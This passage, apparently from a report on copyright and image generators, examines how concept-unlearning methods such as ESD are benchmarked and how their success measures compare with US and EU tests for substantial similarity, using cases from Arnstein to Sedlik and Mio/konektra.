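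They also tested ESD-x on people. Thirteen participants saw five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made a sixth picture. Across five contemporary targets, including McKernan, the average ratings were:

| Sixth picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the same artist | 3.85 |
| Output of the original model, with the artist's name | 3.21 |
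| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Output after ESD-x | 1.12 |

The original model imitated the artists about as well as a similar human artist did, and ESD-x clearly suppressed their styles. It is much less clear that ESD-x prevented any infringement. Gandikota and colleagues report that they had not seen the model copy particular works even before the erasure. The comparison artists, such as Kirbi Fagan for McKernan, scored 3.16 for resemblance by painting their own pictures, so work can resemble another artist's that closely and still be lawful. ESD-x brought the model's score far below that level.

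### How benchmarks score erasure

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, found that most earlier papers on style unlearning showed readers some sample pictures and measured little. They built a benchmark from 400 photographs, twenty for each of twenty kinds of object. A commercial photo-editing service, Fotor, converted every photograph into sixty styles. Zhang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on the results, so that it could draw each object in each style, and trained a classifier to recognise both. They then applied nine unlearning methods and computed four main scores:

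- Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures from prompts for the target that the classifier does *not* recognise as the target.
- In-domain retain accuracy is the share of correctly recognised pictures in the target's own domain, such as other styles when the target is a style.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy is the same share for the other domain, such as objects when the target is a style.
- FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the overall statistics of two sets of pictures. A lower number means that the generated set is closer to the comparison set, and researchers read it as a measure of image quality.

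ESD and another method, UCE, both reached an unlearning accuracy of about 98 per cent on styles. But after ESD, the classifier recognised 81 per cent of pictures in other styles and 94 per cent of objects. After UCE, it recognised 60 and 48 per cent. By unlearning accuracy alone, any output that the classifier fails to recognise counts as a success. When ESD erased objects, many of its pictures turned into something like waves or foliage, which the classifier labelled "sea" and "trees".

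The classifier is accurate because the styles are artificial. It was right about 98 per cent of the time on the Fotor styles. A comparable classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on WikiArt, an online collection of real art, recognised the style of 85 per cent of real paintings but only 57 per cent of generated ones. They treat the uniformity of their dataset as a strength, which it is for comparing methods. But a photograph of a dog that Fotor has filtered to look like a Van Gogh is not a copy of any Van Gogh picture, so the benchmark measures style without any reference work.

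Moon and colleagues test seven unlearning methods on more realistic prompts. For each of 33 targets, a language model writes 10,000 prompts, such as "Pikachu sheltering from the rain under a small umbrella". Further prompts test translations into five languages and deliberate attacks. Most characters and artists have no ready-made classifier, so an AI model that can interpret pictures (a judge model) decides whether the target is present. It first receives three reference pictures made by the original generator, not by the artist or studio. The judge model therefore checks whether the unlearned model still draws Pikachu as the original generator did. If the original generator drew a character incorrectly, the references contain the same mistake.

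One published example shows that an artist's name can cover more than a style. The target was Édouard Manet's painting style, and the prompt put Manet himself at an outdoor café. The judge model found a match partly because of the brushwork and partly because the picture showed a bearded man in a hat. The match therefore rested partly on Manet's appearance, which his copyright would never have covered.

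Moon and colleagues also test for damage to concepts close to the target. They generate ten pictures for each of the 100 dictionary words that CLIP places nearest to the target, and count how often the picture shows what the word names. After ESD removed Pikachu, the model drew a recognisable banana in two pictures out of ten, down from eight. On average across the ten style targets, RECELER, the most effective method at removing the target, cut the share of pictures containing it from 64 to 4 per cent, but the success rate on neighbouring words fell from 70 to 34 per cent. A gentler method, AC, preserved nearly all the neighbours but left the target in 41 per cent of the pictures.

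Fixed lists of prompts become outdated, and none exists for something as specific as one particular badger. Two recent papers use a language model to write the test instead. *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (2025) uses one to suggest concepts related to the target. After ESD erased Mickey Mouse, CLIP no longer labelled any of the pictures as Mickey, which the paper calls successful "in that sense". When the target was a Formula 1 car, erasing it tended to do the most damage to the concepts most similar to it.

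In a 2026 paper in CVF's workshop proceedings *Machine Unlearning for Vision*, Mahan, Yeats and colleagues go further and have the language model divide a target's attributes into unique and shared ones. For Harry Potter, Hogwarts and Quidditch are unique, while wands and potions are shared with other stories. This looks much like filtration. The tool then uses the unique attributes to write prompts that might bring the target back. For Mickey Mouse, however, it lists ten shared attributes, including ears, gloves and a nose, and no unique ones. A test that checks one attribute at a time can miss the combination, which is what makes Mickey protectable. It would work better for the badger, at least if the language model listed his crooked stripe as a unique attribute.

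### Targets that copyright leaves free

These benchmarks also include painters whose work is no longer in copyright. The ten painters Moon and colleagues use are Warhol, Renoir, Monet, Kahlo, Lichtenstein, Cézanne, Picasso, Mondrian, Van Gogh and Manet. Renoir, Monet, Cézanne, Van Gogh and Manet had all died by the end of 1926, and their paintings are in the public domain. Anyone may copy a Monet or paint a new picture in his style. Yet ESD scores better than AC because it reduces the share of recognisable Monets from 67 to 7 per cent, while AC leaves 40 per cent.

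Researchers can reasonably use Monet as a stand-in for a living illustrator when they compare unlearning methods. Image generators reproduce his style well, so a method that fails on him would probably fail on a living illustrator too, and the experiment puts nobody's rights at stake. However, results on Monet do not help a developer decide what score is good enough, because no degree of resemblance to his work would infringe copyright.

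Other unlearning targets are even broader. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* takes ten styles from UnlearnCanvas, including Impressionism, Cubism, Cartoon and Crayon, and generates 5,000 pictures for each. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) also erases "Cartoon style". Even Sobel leaves genres free for anyone to use, and crayon is a drawing medium rather than a genre. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) still warns in its ethics statement that generators can reproduce "copyrighted styles".

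Ma and colleagues take an explicit legal position. Drawing on advice from artists and lawyers, they contend that an artist's unique painting style is creative expression that deserves legal protection. Their dataset, CPDM, has four categories:

- about 1,500 works by 100 artists from WikiArt, to represent styles;
- 200 portraits of people;
- 200 animated characters and similar figures;
- 200 illustrations by an anonymous artist who gave permission.

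The portraits concern a person's right to control the use of their face, which is separate from copyright. The style category assumes an answer to a question on which Sobel and Buccafusco disagree, and that answer goes further than even Sobel's.

The same assumption is built into their measure of similarity. For an original picture and a generated one, they compute a semantic distance $M_{sem}$, which is the mean squared difference between the two lists of numbers that CLIP produces. They also compute a style distance $M_{style}$ from another image network. At four of its stages, they build a table called a Gram matrix, which records which visual features occur together, and add up the weighted differences between the two pictures' tables. The final score is

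$$CM = 1 - \text{Norm}(M_{sem} \times M_{style})^2,$$

where Norm replaces any product below 1 with 1 and any product above 50 with 50, and then divides by 49. A score near 1 signals a high potential for infringement.

Buccafusco's rule requires both semantic and stylistic closeness. The formula multiplies the two distances, so a picture that is very close in one respect can score high however far away it is in the other. In a made-up example, a near-copy of *The Night Ferry* has a distance of 1 on both measures, so the product is 1 and the score is 0.9996. The fox on a bicycle, a different subject in the illustrator's style, might have a semantic distance of 10 and a style distance of 0.1, which gives the same product and the same score.

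Gram matrices also discard position. They record that scratchy lines occur with pale washes, but not that the boat is in the bottom left corner. The placing of boat, wash and moon is the most clearly protected feature of *The Night Ferry*, and only the CLIP half of the score can reflect it. Ma and colleagues checked their metric against the judgements of ordinary people and artists. Agreement with those judgements would show that the metric tracks the resemblance people see, but people also see resemblance in features that copyright doesn't protect.

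### Spiderman, Mickey Mouse and Snoopy

Bogen and colleagues explain why better benchmarks would not close the gap entirely. Besides the two mismatches between removal and suppression, they list three others: models differ from their outputs, outputs differ from their uses, and unlearning has side effects. They also show how hard it is to decide what to remove, using Spiderman as an example. If a developer deletes every copyrighted picture of him that it can find, the training set may still contain pictures of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. To be thorough, the developer could also delete comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That would be absurd, but deleting only the copyrighted pictures removes too little, and the word "Spiderman" does not define a stopping point between the two.

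Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow other people to reuse them on certain terms. The training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own photographs, including some from Disney World. When Bogen and colleagues entered the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model drew a figure that they think a court could find substantially similar to the character. In this respect, CommonCanvas resembles a model that has kept a concept after being retrained without the offending pictures.

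Suppressing outputs is also difficult. Bogen and colleagues argue that no measure of similarity can identify all and only the works that are substantially similar in law. Copying a colour scheme may matter for one work and not for another. A technique that suppresses outputs close to one picture of Mickey Mouse may not work for a different picture of him. Whether an output infringes can also depend on how somebody uses it, since a parody may be fair use and a picture that never leaves the user's computer is unlikely to lead to liability. The generator has no information about that later use when it produces the picture.

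These difficulties are more severe for some targets than for others. In *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* (2023), the legal scholar Matthew Sag argues that the more abstractly copyright protects a work, the more likely a generator is to copy it, which he calls the Snoopy problem. A model seldom memorises a particular picture unless the training set contains many copies of it. Snoopy, however, appears in many different pictures captioned with his name, so the model learns what they have in common, which is the character. Copyright protects the character in new poses and settings as well as old ones, so a model can infringe without memorising any single drawing.

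This helps to explain why the badger is an easier target for unlearning than the illustrator. Pictures of the badger share a name in their captions and a set of traits that copyright protects in combination, so the concept and the protected expression nearly coincide. The illustrator's pictures also share a name in their captions, but they have mostly her style in common, which copyright doesn't protect. The protected arrangement in *The Night Ferry* occurs in one picture. A method that erases whatever the model associates with her name will therefore affect her style most and may barely affect the protected part of her work.

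### When the two results come apart

The table below compares removing a concept with removing infringing output. The concept is gone if prompts with the target's name no longer produce pictures that a classifier recognises as the target. The infringing output is gone if no prompt makes the model produce a picture that a court would probably find infringing.

| | Infringing output gone | Infringing output present |
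|---|---|---|
| Concept gone | The badger's name produces an ordinary badger in a blue jersey, and so does a detailed description of him. | The badger's name produces an ordinary badger. A request for a stout badger with a white stripe bending over his left eye and a yellow raincoat fastened one button out, without the name, still produces the studio's character. |
| Concept present | "Mickey Mouse in 1928" produces the black-and-white mouse of *Steamboat Willie*, with no additions from later cartoons. | The badger's name still produces the studio's character, complete with stripe and raincoat. |

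The concept score is right about infringement in the diagonal cells but falsely reassuring in the top right cell. ESD-x is especially likely to put a model in that cell because it changes how the model responds to the name. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem when they used software to search for prompts that would bring back an unlearned target. Unlearning accuracy fell below 60 per cent for every method they attacked, including those that had scored over 90 per cent on ordinary prompts.

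More thorough prompting would be enough to detect the badger, since a classifier trained to recognise him would do so however the user had asked. It would not always be enough to detect copying of the illustrator's work. Suppose a user's description of *The Night Ferry* produces the girl in her knitted hat, the three-legged dog, the boat in its corner and the moon in its place, all in thick, glossy oil paint. A perfect detector of the illustrator's style would correctly report that the style was absent, even though the picture copied her characters and arrangement.

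The bottom left cell contains the opposite error. *Steamboat Willie* entered the public domain in the United States at the start of 2024, and the 1929 cartoons, in which Mickey first wore white gloves, followed a year later. Disney can still claim original features from later cartoons, such as the pupils added at the end of the 1930s, and trademark law still restricts the use of Mickey as a brand. But copying the 1928 Mickey does not infringe US copyright, and an evaluator who counts every recognisable Mickey will still record a failure. In an example from Moon and colleagues, the judge model identifies Mickey by his black ears, red shorts and white gloves. At least the ears and gloves are now in the public domain, so a detector of this kind cannot distinguish the early Mickey from later versions that Disney can still protect.

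### Whether a broad concept is a safe margin

A developer might accept the second kind of error, a target that is too broad, as a safety margin. Copyright does not oblige anyone to generate Mickey Mouse, a lawsuit costs far more than a disappointed user, and nobody can say exactly where protected expression begins.

For some content, the whole concept is the right target. A developer that wants no nudity in its outputs, for example, doesn't need to compare them with a reference work. Much of the evaluation software was developed for such cases and still suits them. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) offers a common software library with twelve unlearning methods and nine measures. The library can handle any concept, and its public leaderboard compares the methods on nudity.

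Unlearning a whole concept can remove more than the target's protected expression. Some of what is lost is in the public domain. A model that has unlearned Monet cannot help a museum make a poster for its Monet exhibition, and one that has unlearned Mickey cannot draw the *Steamboat Willie* version for a film historian. Unlearning can also make a model worse at producing other artists' styles. When ESD erased Van Gogh in the tests by Moon and colleagues, recognisable results for the prompt "Manet" fell from ten pictures in ten to four, and for "Renoir" from nine to one. If the target were a living painter, the artists who lose out would be people like Kirbi Fagan, whose work merely resembles the target's.

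Erasing a character can also remove ideas and stock figures, which copyright does not protect. After ESD erased Mickey Mouse, the model drew a king in none of ten attempts, compared with seven for the original model. Ten pictures per word is a small sample, so the exact numbers mean little, but protecting a cartoon mouse's copyright does not justify losing the ability to draw kings. Minnie Mouse also fell from nine to zero, which a developer may regret less because Disney still holds rights in her later appearances. Erasure also removes parodies and critical uses of a character, as well as pictures that the studio has licensed.

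A broad target provides a safety margin, which might justify these losses, only if it includes everything the narrow target would have included. A concept defined by a name does not. It can wrongly include Renoir and kings while still missing the badger when nobody names him and *The Night Ferry* in oil paint. Stronger erasure increases the first error without necessarily reducing the second.

A developer could choose a narrower target. Zhang and colleagues tried removing combinations, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, which are roughly what Buccafusco's rule would require a developer to suppress. ESD kept 91 per cent of the targeted pictures from being recognised, but the classifier then recognised the style in only 5 per cent of Van Gogh pictures of other things, and the object in only 15 per cent of pictures of dogs in other styles. With SalUn, those two figures were 62 and 71 per cent,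 but only 42 per cent of the targeted pictures went unrecognised. Newer methods may do better, but even a combination of style and subject is much broader than one picture of a girl and a dog in a boat. Whatever a model's score for the concept, the developer still has to compare its outputs with the reference works.

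## Choosing a test of similarity in the United States

American courts have no single test for substantial similarity. The federal appeals courts each cover a region, called a circuit, and have developed tests that differ in who compares the works, what that person ignores and what decides the outcome. A developer that wants to base its success criterion on one of these tests has to choose which to use.

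The choice of test can change the result for a single picture. Suppose the developer has unlearned the badger's name, and a user asks for a charcoal drawing of an old badger in a storm. The generator draws a thin, wretched animal beside a motorway at night, unlike the studio's stout, pompous cartoon. But a white stripe bends over his left eye, and he wears a misbuttoned yellow raincoat, one button out of line, which is the only colour in the drawing.

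### The ordinary observer

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, set out an early test that is still influential in *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946). Ira Arnstein, a songwriter, accused Cole Porter of copying "Begin the Beguine" and other hits from his songs, and said that Porter's "stooges" had been following him. Judge Jerome Frank found parts of the story far-fetched but sent the case to a jury, which found for Porter.

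Frank separated the issue of whether Porter had copied at all from the issue of whether he had copied too much. Musicians could testify as experts on the first issue and dissect the songs. The second depended on the response of "lay listeners", the audience for popular songs, and dissection was irrelevant to it. Learned Hand adapted the idea to pictures in a 1960 case about dress fabric. He thought two designs too similar if an ordinary observer who was not looking for the differences would tend to overlook them and find the same aesthetic appeal in both.

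Jurors therefore compare the two works as wholes, without first filtering anything out, and decide by their overall response. The studio could easily lose over the charcoal badger, because jurors would notice the differences without looking for them. But a juror might also recognize the badger within a second and consider the charcoal and the weather irrelevant. Neither Frank's wording nor Hand's settles which response should count. The audience matters too, because children who have seen every film may notice the stripe before their parents do.

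### The more discerning observer

An ordinary observer may find two works similar because of material that nobody owns. The Second Circuit addressed this problem in *Folio Impressions v. Byer California* (1991), which concerned a fabric with roses printed over a public-domain background. The court held that when a work includes public-domain material, the observer should be "more discerning" and look for similarity in what the author added.

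The more discerning observer test is harder to apply than it sounds, because the observer has to disregard unprotected elements and still respond to the whole that they help make up. In *Knitwaves v. Lollytogs* (1995), a case about children's sweaters decorated with leaves and squirrels, the defendant wanted the court to compare only the elements that copyright would protect on their own. The Second Circuit refused, because copyright also protects an original arrangement of unprotected elements. It compared the sweaters' "total concept and feel" and found infringement. The Motion Picture Association's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026) points out that the Second Circuit still considers total concept and feel whichever test it applies.

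With the charcoal badger, this observer would ignore what all badgers and raincoats have in common and pay more attention to the crooked stripe and the wrong button. That helps the studio, although the drawing still feels very different from the films.

Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, applied the test to a language model in October 2025. Authors including George R. R. Martin had sued OpenAI, and the company asked Stein to dismiss their claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their copyrights. Stein compared Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones* with ChatGPT's summary of it. He held that a more discerning observer could easily find the two substantially similar, because the summary repeated the novel's plot, characters and themes and conveyed its overall tone and feel. He let the claim proceed, which means only that a jury could reasonably side with the authors, and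 he left fair use for later. Matthew Sag, the legal scholar who described the Snoopy problem, objected that Wikipedia's summaries of novels could infringe by the same reasoning.

A developer trying to make a model unlearn a book could find that it no longer reproduces Martin's sentences and declare success, even though it still produces the kind of summary that Stein thought a jury might find infringing. On Hand's scale from a play's full text to its bare theme, a detailed summary is somewhere in the middle. A criterion for a novel therefore has to cover plot and characters as well as wording, and state how much detail the model may still reproduce.

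### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

Few ordinary observers can read source code, so the Second Circuit needed another approach for *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A programmer who left Computer Associates for Altai had taken code with him and used it for about 30 per cent of an Altai program. When Computer Associates sued, Altai had other programmers rewrite those parts without seeing the old code, much as a developer might retrain a model without the disputed pictures. Altai accepted that it owed damages for the first version. The appeal was about whether the rewritten program was still too similar in structure. The court proceeded in three steps:

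1. Abstraction: describe the plaintiff's program at several levels, from the individual instructions up to its general purpose.
2. Filtration: at each level, remove the ideas, anything that efficiency or outside requirements such as compatibility dictated, and anything in the public domain.
3. Comparison: check whether the defendant copied any of what remains, and how important the copied part is to the plaintiff's whole program.

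Experts may help the court with all of this. Altai won, because little of what the two programs shared survived filtration.

The test is not limited to software. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and several neighbouring states, applied it to wooden dolls in 1996. For the badger, the most general description would be "a badger" and the most specific would record every line of a drawing. Between them is a badger with a stripe that bends over his left eye and a yellow raincoat fastened one button out. Filtration removes ordinary badger anatomy, raincoats and the colour yellow. It leaves the bend in the stripe, the wrong button and the combination of both with the coat, all of which appear in the charcoal drawing. The studio would argue that people recognise him by these features, and it would probably win. The drawing's gloomy mood would hardly matter, because an infringer does not escape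 liability by adding its own material.

But filtering the features one by one can leave nothing to compare, as it would with *The Night Ferry*.

### The Ninth Circuit's two steps

A trial judge made roughly this mistake in *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card Co.* (1970). The two companies' cards shared mostly ideas or stock elements, such as common phrases, so he found no copying of protected expression. The Ninth Circuit reversed because it considered the text, drawings and layout together and found the cards the same "in total concept and feel". Judge Johnstone recounts this history in his concurrence in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026). He reads the phrase as originally meaning roughly what courts now call selection and arrangement.

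The Ninth Circuit built its own test around the phrase "total concept and feel" in *Sid & Marty Krofft Television Productions v. McDonald's* (1977). The makers of the children's television series *H.R. Pufnstuf* complained that McDonald's commercials had copied their show, and in particular that Mayor McCheese was copied from Pufnstuf. The court first compared the ideas behind the works under an extrinsic test, using criteria such as subject, setting and type of artwork. Ordinary people then compared the expression under an intrinsic test. The court upheld the jury's verdict against McDonald's because the commercials had captured the show's total concept and feel, despite differences in clothing, colours and mannerisms.

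Comparing ideas was an odd way to begin, since copyright does not protect them. By 1990 judges had added so much to the extrinsic list, including theme and mood, that it covered nearly everything concrete in a work. In *Shaw v. Lindheim* the court therefore redefined the extrinsic test as an objective comparison of expression and the intrinsic test as a subjective one. It conceded that the intrinsic test was now "virtually devoid of analysis". The current procedure is as follows:

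1. The court filters out the elements that copyright does not protect.
2. Under the extrinsic test, it compares what remains, including any original selection and arrangement. Experts may testify. If the similarity is too slight, the judge can end the case without a trial.
3. Under the intrinsic test, the jury compares the works as wholes, without expert help, and decides whether an ordinary reasonable person would find their total concept and feel substantially similar.
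4. The plaintiff wins only if the works are similar under both tests.

The full court reaffirmed this procedure in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), after a jury had found that "Stairway to Heaven" did not infringe an earlier instrumental called "Taurus". It also abolished the Ninth Circuit's rule of accepting weaker similarity where the defendant had better access to the work. Under that rule, the studio could have won with a vaguer likeness, because a generator trained on every frame of the badger's films would have had about as much access as possible. The court also held that someone who claims copyright in a selection and arrangement must show that the defendant took substantially the same combination, not merely some of the same elements.

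### Filtration in the *Top Gun* case

On January 2, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided two appeals, one at the extrinsic step and the other at the intrinsic step. The first was about "Top Guns", Ehud Yonay's 1983 magazine article on the US Navy's school for fighter pilots. The owners of his copyright sued Paramount over the 2022 film *Top Gun: Maverick*. The trial judge ruled for Paramount without a jury, and Judge Miller (2026) upheld that decision in *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corp*.

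According to IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment for Paramount* (2026), the court considered plot, themes, dialogue, mood, setting, pace, characters and sequence of events, and found no meaningful similarity in any of them. The article and the film resemble each other because both depict the same real training program, but copyright does not protect facts, so Yonay's heirs could not rely on that resemblance. Copyright does protect the article's "vivid phrasing and innovative structure", but neither appeared in the film.

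A developer could treat facts about badgers in the same way. Real badgers have striped faces, so a stripe is not evidence of copying protected expression, but the bend in the stripe over the left eye is.

Filtration does not remove all disagreement. The Daily Journal's *9th Circuit's Top Gun copyright ruling crashes and burns* criticises the decision and notes that the trial judge had admitted Paramount's literary expert but not the Yonays'. The heirs petitioned the Supreme Court to take the case in July (*Yonay Petition*, 2026), arguing that the circuits disagree and that the Ninth Circuit's test unfairly favours infringers and burdens the right to a jury. Whoever lists the elements has a lot of influence over the result, both in court and in unlearning experiments.

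### A photograph of Miles Davis and a tattoo

The other appeal involved a portrait of the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis that Jeffrey Sedlik photographed in 1989. It shows Davis dimly lit against a black background, with a finger to his pursed lips. Sedlik arranged Davis's fingers to suggest a series of musical notes, adjusted his hair, chose his clothes and jewellery, and directed his expression.

In 2017 Katherine Von Drachenberg, a tattoo artist and television personality known as Kat Von D, offered her friend Blake Farmer a free tattoo. Farmer sent Sedlik's photograph to Von Drachenberg's assistant as a reference. According to the Ninth Circuit, Von Drachenberg traced the photograph, made a stencil from the tracing and transferred it to Farmer's arm, then did nearly all the shading freehand. She had no licence to use the photograph. Her shop advertised the tattoo on social media as "100%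 exactly the same as the reference".

Sedlik sued over the tattoo, a preparatory sketch and several social media posts. At the trial in January 2024, jurors examined the tattoo on Farmer's arm. Four of the posts showed the photograph itself, so Von Drachenberg conceded that they were substantially similar to it, and the jury found them to be fair use. The jury found that the tattoo, the sketch and four other posts were not substantially similar to the photograph.

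Von Drachenberg testified that she had added shading and texture to the face and altered the waves of the hair to give a sense of movement. She also left out the black background and Sedlik's reflection in Davis's eyes. Still, at the appeal hearing in July 2025, Judge Kim McLane Wardlaw said she was "struggling" to understand the verdict, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Raises Doubts About Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win* (2025). She saw the tattoo as the same photograph in a different medium.

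The three judges nevertheless upheld the verdict. Sedlik needed to show that no reasonable jury could have found against him under either test. The Ninth Circuit's precedents left the intrinsic test to the jury, so the judges would not substitute their own impressions for the jurors'. Since Sedlik had failed the intrinsic test, they did not need to consider the extrinsic one.

### The case against the intrinsic test

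Two of the three judges, Wardlaw and Johnstone, voted to uphold the verdict only because precedent required it. Each wrote a separate opinion that the other joined, and both thought the tattoo infringed.

Wardlaw objects first to the words "total concept and feel". Section 102(b) excludes every "concept" from protection, as the trial judge had told the jurors before instructing them to compare the total concept and feel of the two works. Wardlaw also quotes a passage from a leading treatise, *Nimmer on Copyright*, expressing doubt that a more amorphous term than "feel" exists. A work's feel may come from elements that the court has already filtered out.

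She also thinks that ordinary observers may overlook copying that an analysis would reveal, especially between media. If jurors rarely find that a tattoo feels like a photograph, tattoo artists can copy photographs freely. Jurors may also find unlawful copying where there is none. She cites an example from the Eleventh Circuit, in which one work copies 90 per cent of another but leaves out the small part that copyright protects. Even properly instructed jurors find it hard to say that this is not infringement. She would drop the intrinsic test and concentrate on filtration.

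Johnstone adds that the test favors defendants. A defendant can win before trial if the works are too different under the extrinsic test. A plaintiff has to win under both tests and can almost never do so before trial, because a judge normally may not decide the intrinsic test without a jury. He knows of only one published exception, in which the works were "overwhelmingly identical" and in the same medium. After a verdict, judges can overturn a finding of infringement by applying the extrinsic test themselves, but the Ninth Circuit has never reversed a jury that found no infringement under the intrinsic test. Bloomberg Law's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* reports that Johnstone had complained at the hearing about "unreviewable, subjective determinations".

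These objections apply especially to unlearning. Removing a style tends to change how a picture feels, but the subject and composition may survive, as in *The Night Ferry* in thick oil paint and the badger in charcoal. An evaluator who used only the intrinsic test might approve both pictures for the same reason the jury approved the tattoo, and would be more likely to do so the more thoroughly the developer had changed the style.

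Sedlik asked for a rehearing in February 2026. On June 9, Chief Judge Murguia (2026), in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*, announced that a majority of the eligible active judges had voted to rehear the case en banc, which in the Ninth Circuit normally means before eleven judges. Her order also vacated the January opinion, which is no longer precedent. Older decisions such as *Krofft* and *Skidmore* remain in force. The larger panel heard argument on September 29, and Sedlik's counsel urged it to abolish the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*. The court had not ruled by early December 2026.

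### The case for keeping it

The Motion Picture Association represents the big film companies, including the three that are suing Midjourney. These companies appear in court as both plaintiffs and defendants. In its brief, the association takes no side between Sedlik and Von Drachenberg, but it wants to keep the intrinsic test.

They argue partly from stability, since studios and their lawyers have relied on the two-step procedure for almost fifty years, and Congress could have changed it but has not. They also consider the tattoo case a poor basis for a general rule. A photograph of a face contains few elements that copyright protects, and the appeal judges had seen only pictures of the tattoo. Even if one jury misapplied the test, that would not show that the test fails for films, novels and songs.

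Their main argument is that audiences experience works as wholes. *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors* (Tushnet, 2024), which supported Von Drachenberg, warned that dissecting a work can miss "the forest for the trees". The association gives two examples, both involving McDonald's. In *Krofft*, a comparison of separate elements would have found many differences, but the jury recognised the show's world in the commercials. *Pasillas v. McDonald's* (1991) concerned two Halloween masks of the man in the moon. The court found no substantial similarity in what copyright protects, because one mask had a "stylish, youthful, carefree persona" and the other a "careworn, fatherly character".

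*Pasillas* could help the developer defend the charcoal badger, who is careworn, while the studio's badger is pompous. But that case involved masks of the man in the moon, a stock figure, so little besides his personality could distinguish one mask from another. The studio invented its badger's stripe and buttoning, and both appear in the drawing regardless of the badger's mood.

The argument about wholes has some force for generators. Sobel suspected that they are good at reproducing similarities that people can see but cannot put into words, which a list of elements will miss. But the Ninth Circuit's procedure is badly designed to catch these similarities. A plaintiff has to pass the extrinsic test first, so if the list misses a similarity, the jury may never see the case. If it does, the intrinsic test is only a further requirement for the plaintiff to meet. In 1977 the Kroffts needed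 only similar ideas to reach the second step. Today they would need objectively similar expression, though similarity in how the elements fit together would count. The present test therefore protects wholes less than *Krofft* suggests.

The association accepts that "concept" is the wrong word. It suggests that jurors consider the total "artistic effect" or "artistic impression" instead. This change would remove the conflict with section 102(b), but it would not make the jury's answer any easier to predict or review. A juror who thought the tattoo had a different feel from the photograph would probably say the same about its artistic impression.

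Abolishing the intrinsic test would not make similarity precise either, because courts can use the extrinsic test to decide which similarities count, but not how many are enough. Goldman, one of the experts Bloomberg Law interviewed, doubted that anyone could draw the line between substantial and insubstantial similarity in a way that everyone would like, "or maybe that anyone's gonna like".

### What a developer can write in advance

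A success criterion needs instructions that two evaluators would follow in the same way. The tests allow this to different degrees.

| Test | What the developer can write down | What only a jury can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observer | The reference works, the intended audience, how viewers see the pictures and the exact question they answer | Whether the works have the same appeal despite their differences |
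| More discerning observer | The same, plus a list of elements to disregard | Whether the works still seem alike as wholes once viewers disregard those elements |
| Abstraction, filtration and comparison | The levels of description, each element removed and why, and the elements and combinations that remain | Whether the copied part is important enough, although experts can help with this |
| Extrinsic and intrinsic tests | The filtered list for the first step, the question for the second, and how to combine the results | For the first step, how much shared expression is substantial in a close case; for the second, the whole answer |

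The developer can recruit people to stand in for jurors, or have a judge model apply the written part. Neither can reproduce a verdict, since a real jury hears from both sides and decides one dispute. The developer also has to set a threshold where the law has none. For the badger, the developer might count an output as a failure if it has both the bent stripe and the misbuttoned coat, or if it has one of them and the rest of the figure matches the studio's drawings. This rule is stricter and more rigid than anything a court would adopt, but two evaluators could apply it and get the same result.

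How the developer combines the two steps also matters while *Sedlik* is pending. If it copied the Ninth Circuit's procedure, it would count an output as a failure only when it was similar under both tests, so the charcoal badger would count as a success whenever viewers found the mood different. Under a more cautious criterion, the badger would count as a failure on the extrinsic comparison alone, and the developer would record viewers' impressions separately. This criterion will already match the law's basic structure if the court abolishes the intrinsic test, and will be stricter than the law if the court keeps or rewords it. In the second case, the developer will already have the viewers' answers.

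The illustrator, by contrast, would do best under Hand's version of the ordinary observer test. Someone who sees the fox on a bicycle next to *The Night Ferry* might well find the same aesthetic appeal in both. An extrinsic comparison would filter out the pale washes, the scratchy line and the tiny figure as individual elements, leaving only their combination, which under *Skidmore* would have to be substantially the same as the combination in her picture. Even in New York, though, she would have to persuade a judge to let a jury see the fox, and a court there dismissed Hayuk's claim against Starbucks before it reached a jury.

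## The European test and the exception for pastiche

Courts in the European Union would handle both complaints differently from American courts. Since December 2025 they cannot decide a copyright claim by comparing two works' overall impressions, which is roughly what American jurors do when they compare "total concept and feel". They may also have to consider an exception that allows some open imitation, even when it copies protected expression.

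Each member state applies its own copyright statute, but much of it follows EU directives. When a national court is unsure what a directive means, it can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which interprets the directive and leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

### Creative elements that reappear

The Court of Justice stated the current test on December 4, 2025, in *Mio/konektra*, which covers two disputes about furniture. A Swedish manufacturer, Asplund, complained that the retailer Mio sold dining tables very similar to its own. A Swiss manufacturer, USM, complained that the online shop konektra sold a shelving system identical to its own. Swedish and German courts had asked the Court when such objects count as works and how to recognise an infringement.

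The national court has to begin with the earlier work. Copyright covers the author's free and creative choices, so it doesn't protect anything dictated by technical constraints. Judges also may not presume that a free choice is creative. IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025) says they must "seek out and identify" the creative choices in the object itself. Familiar shapes can qualify for protection through their arrangement, much as they can in the United States.

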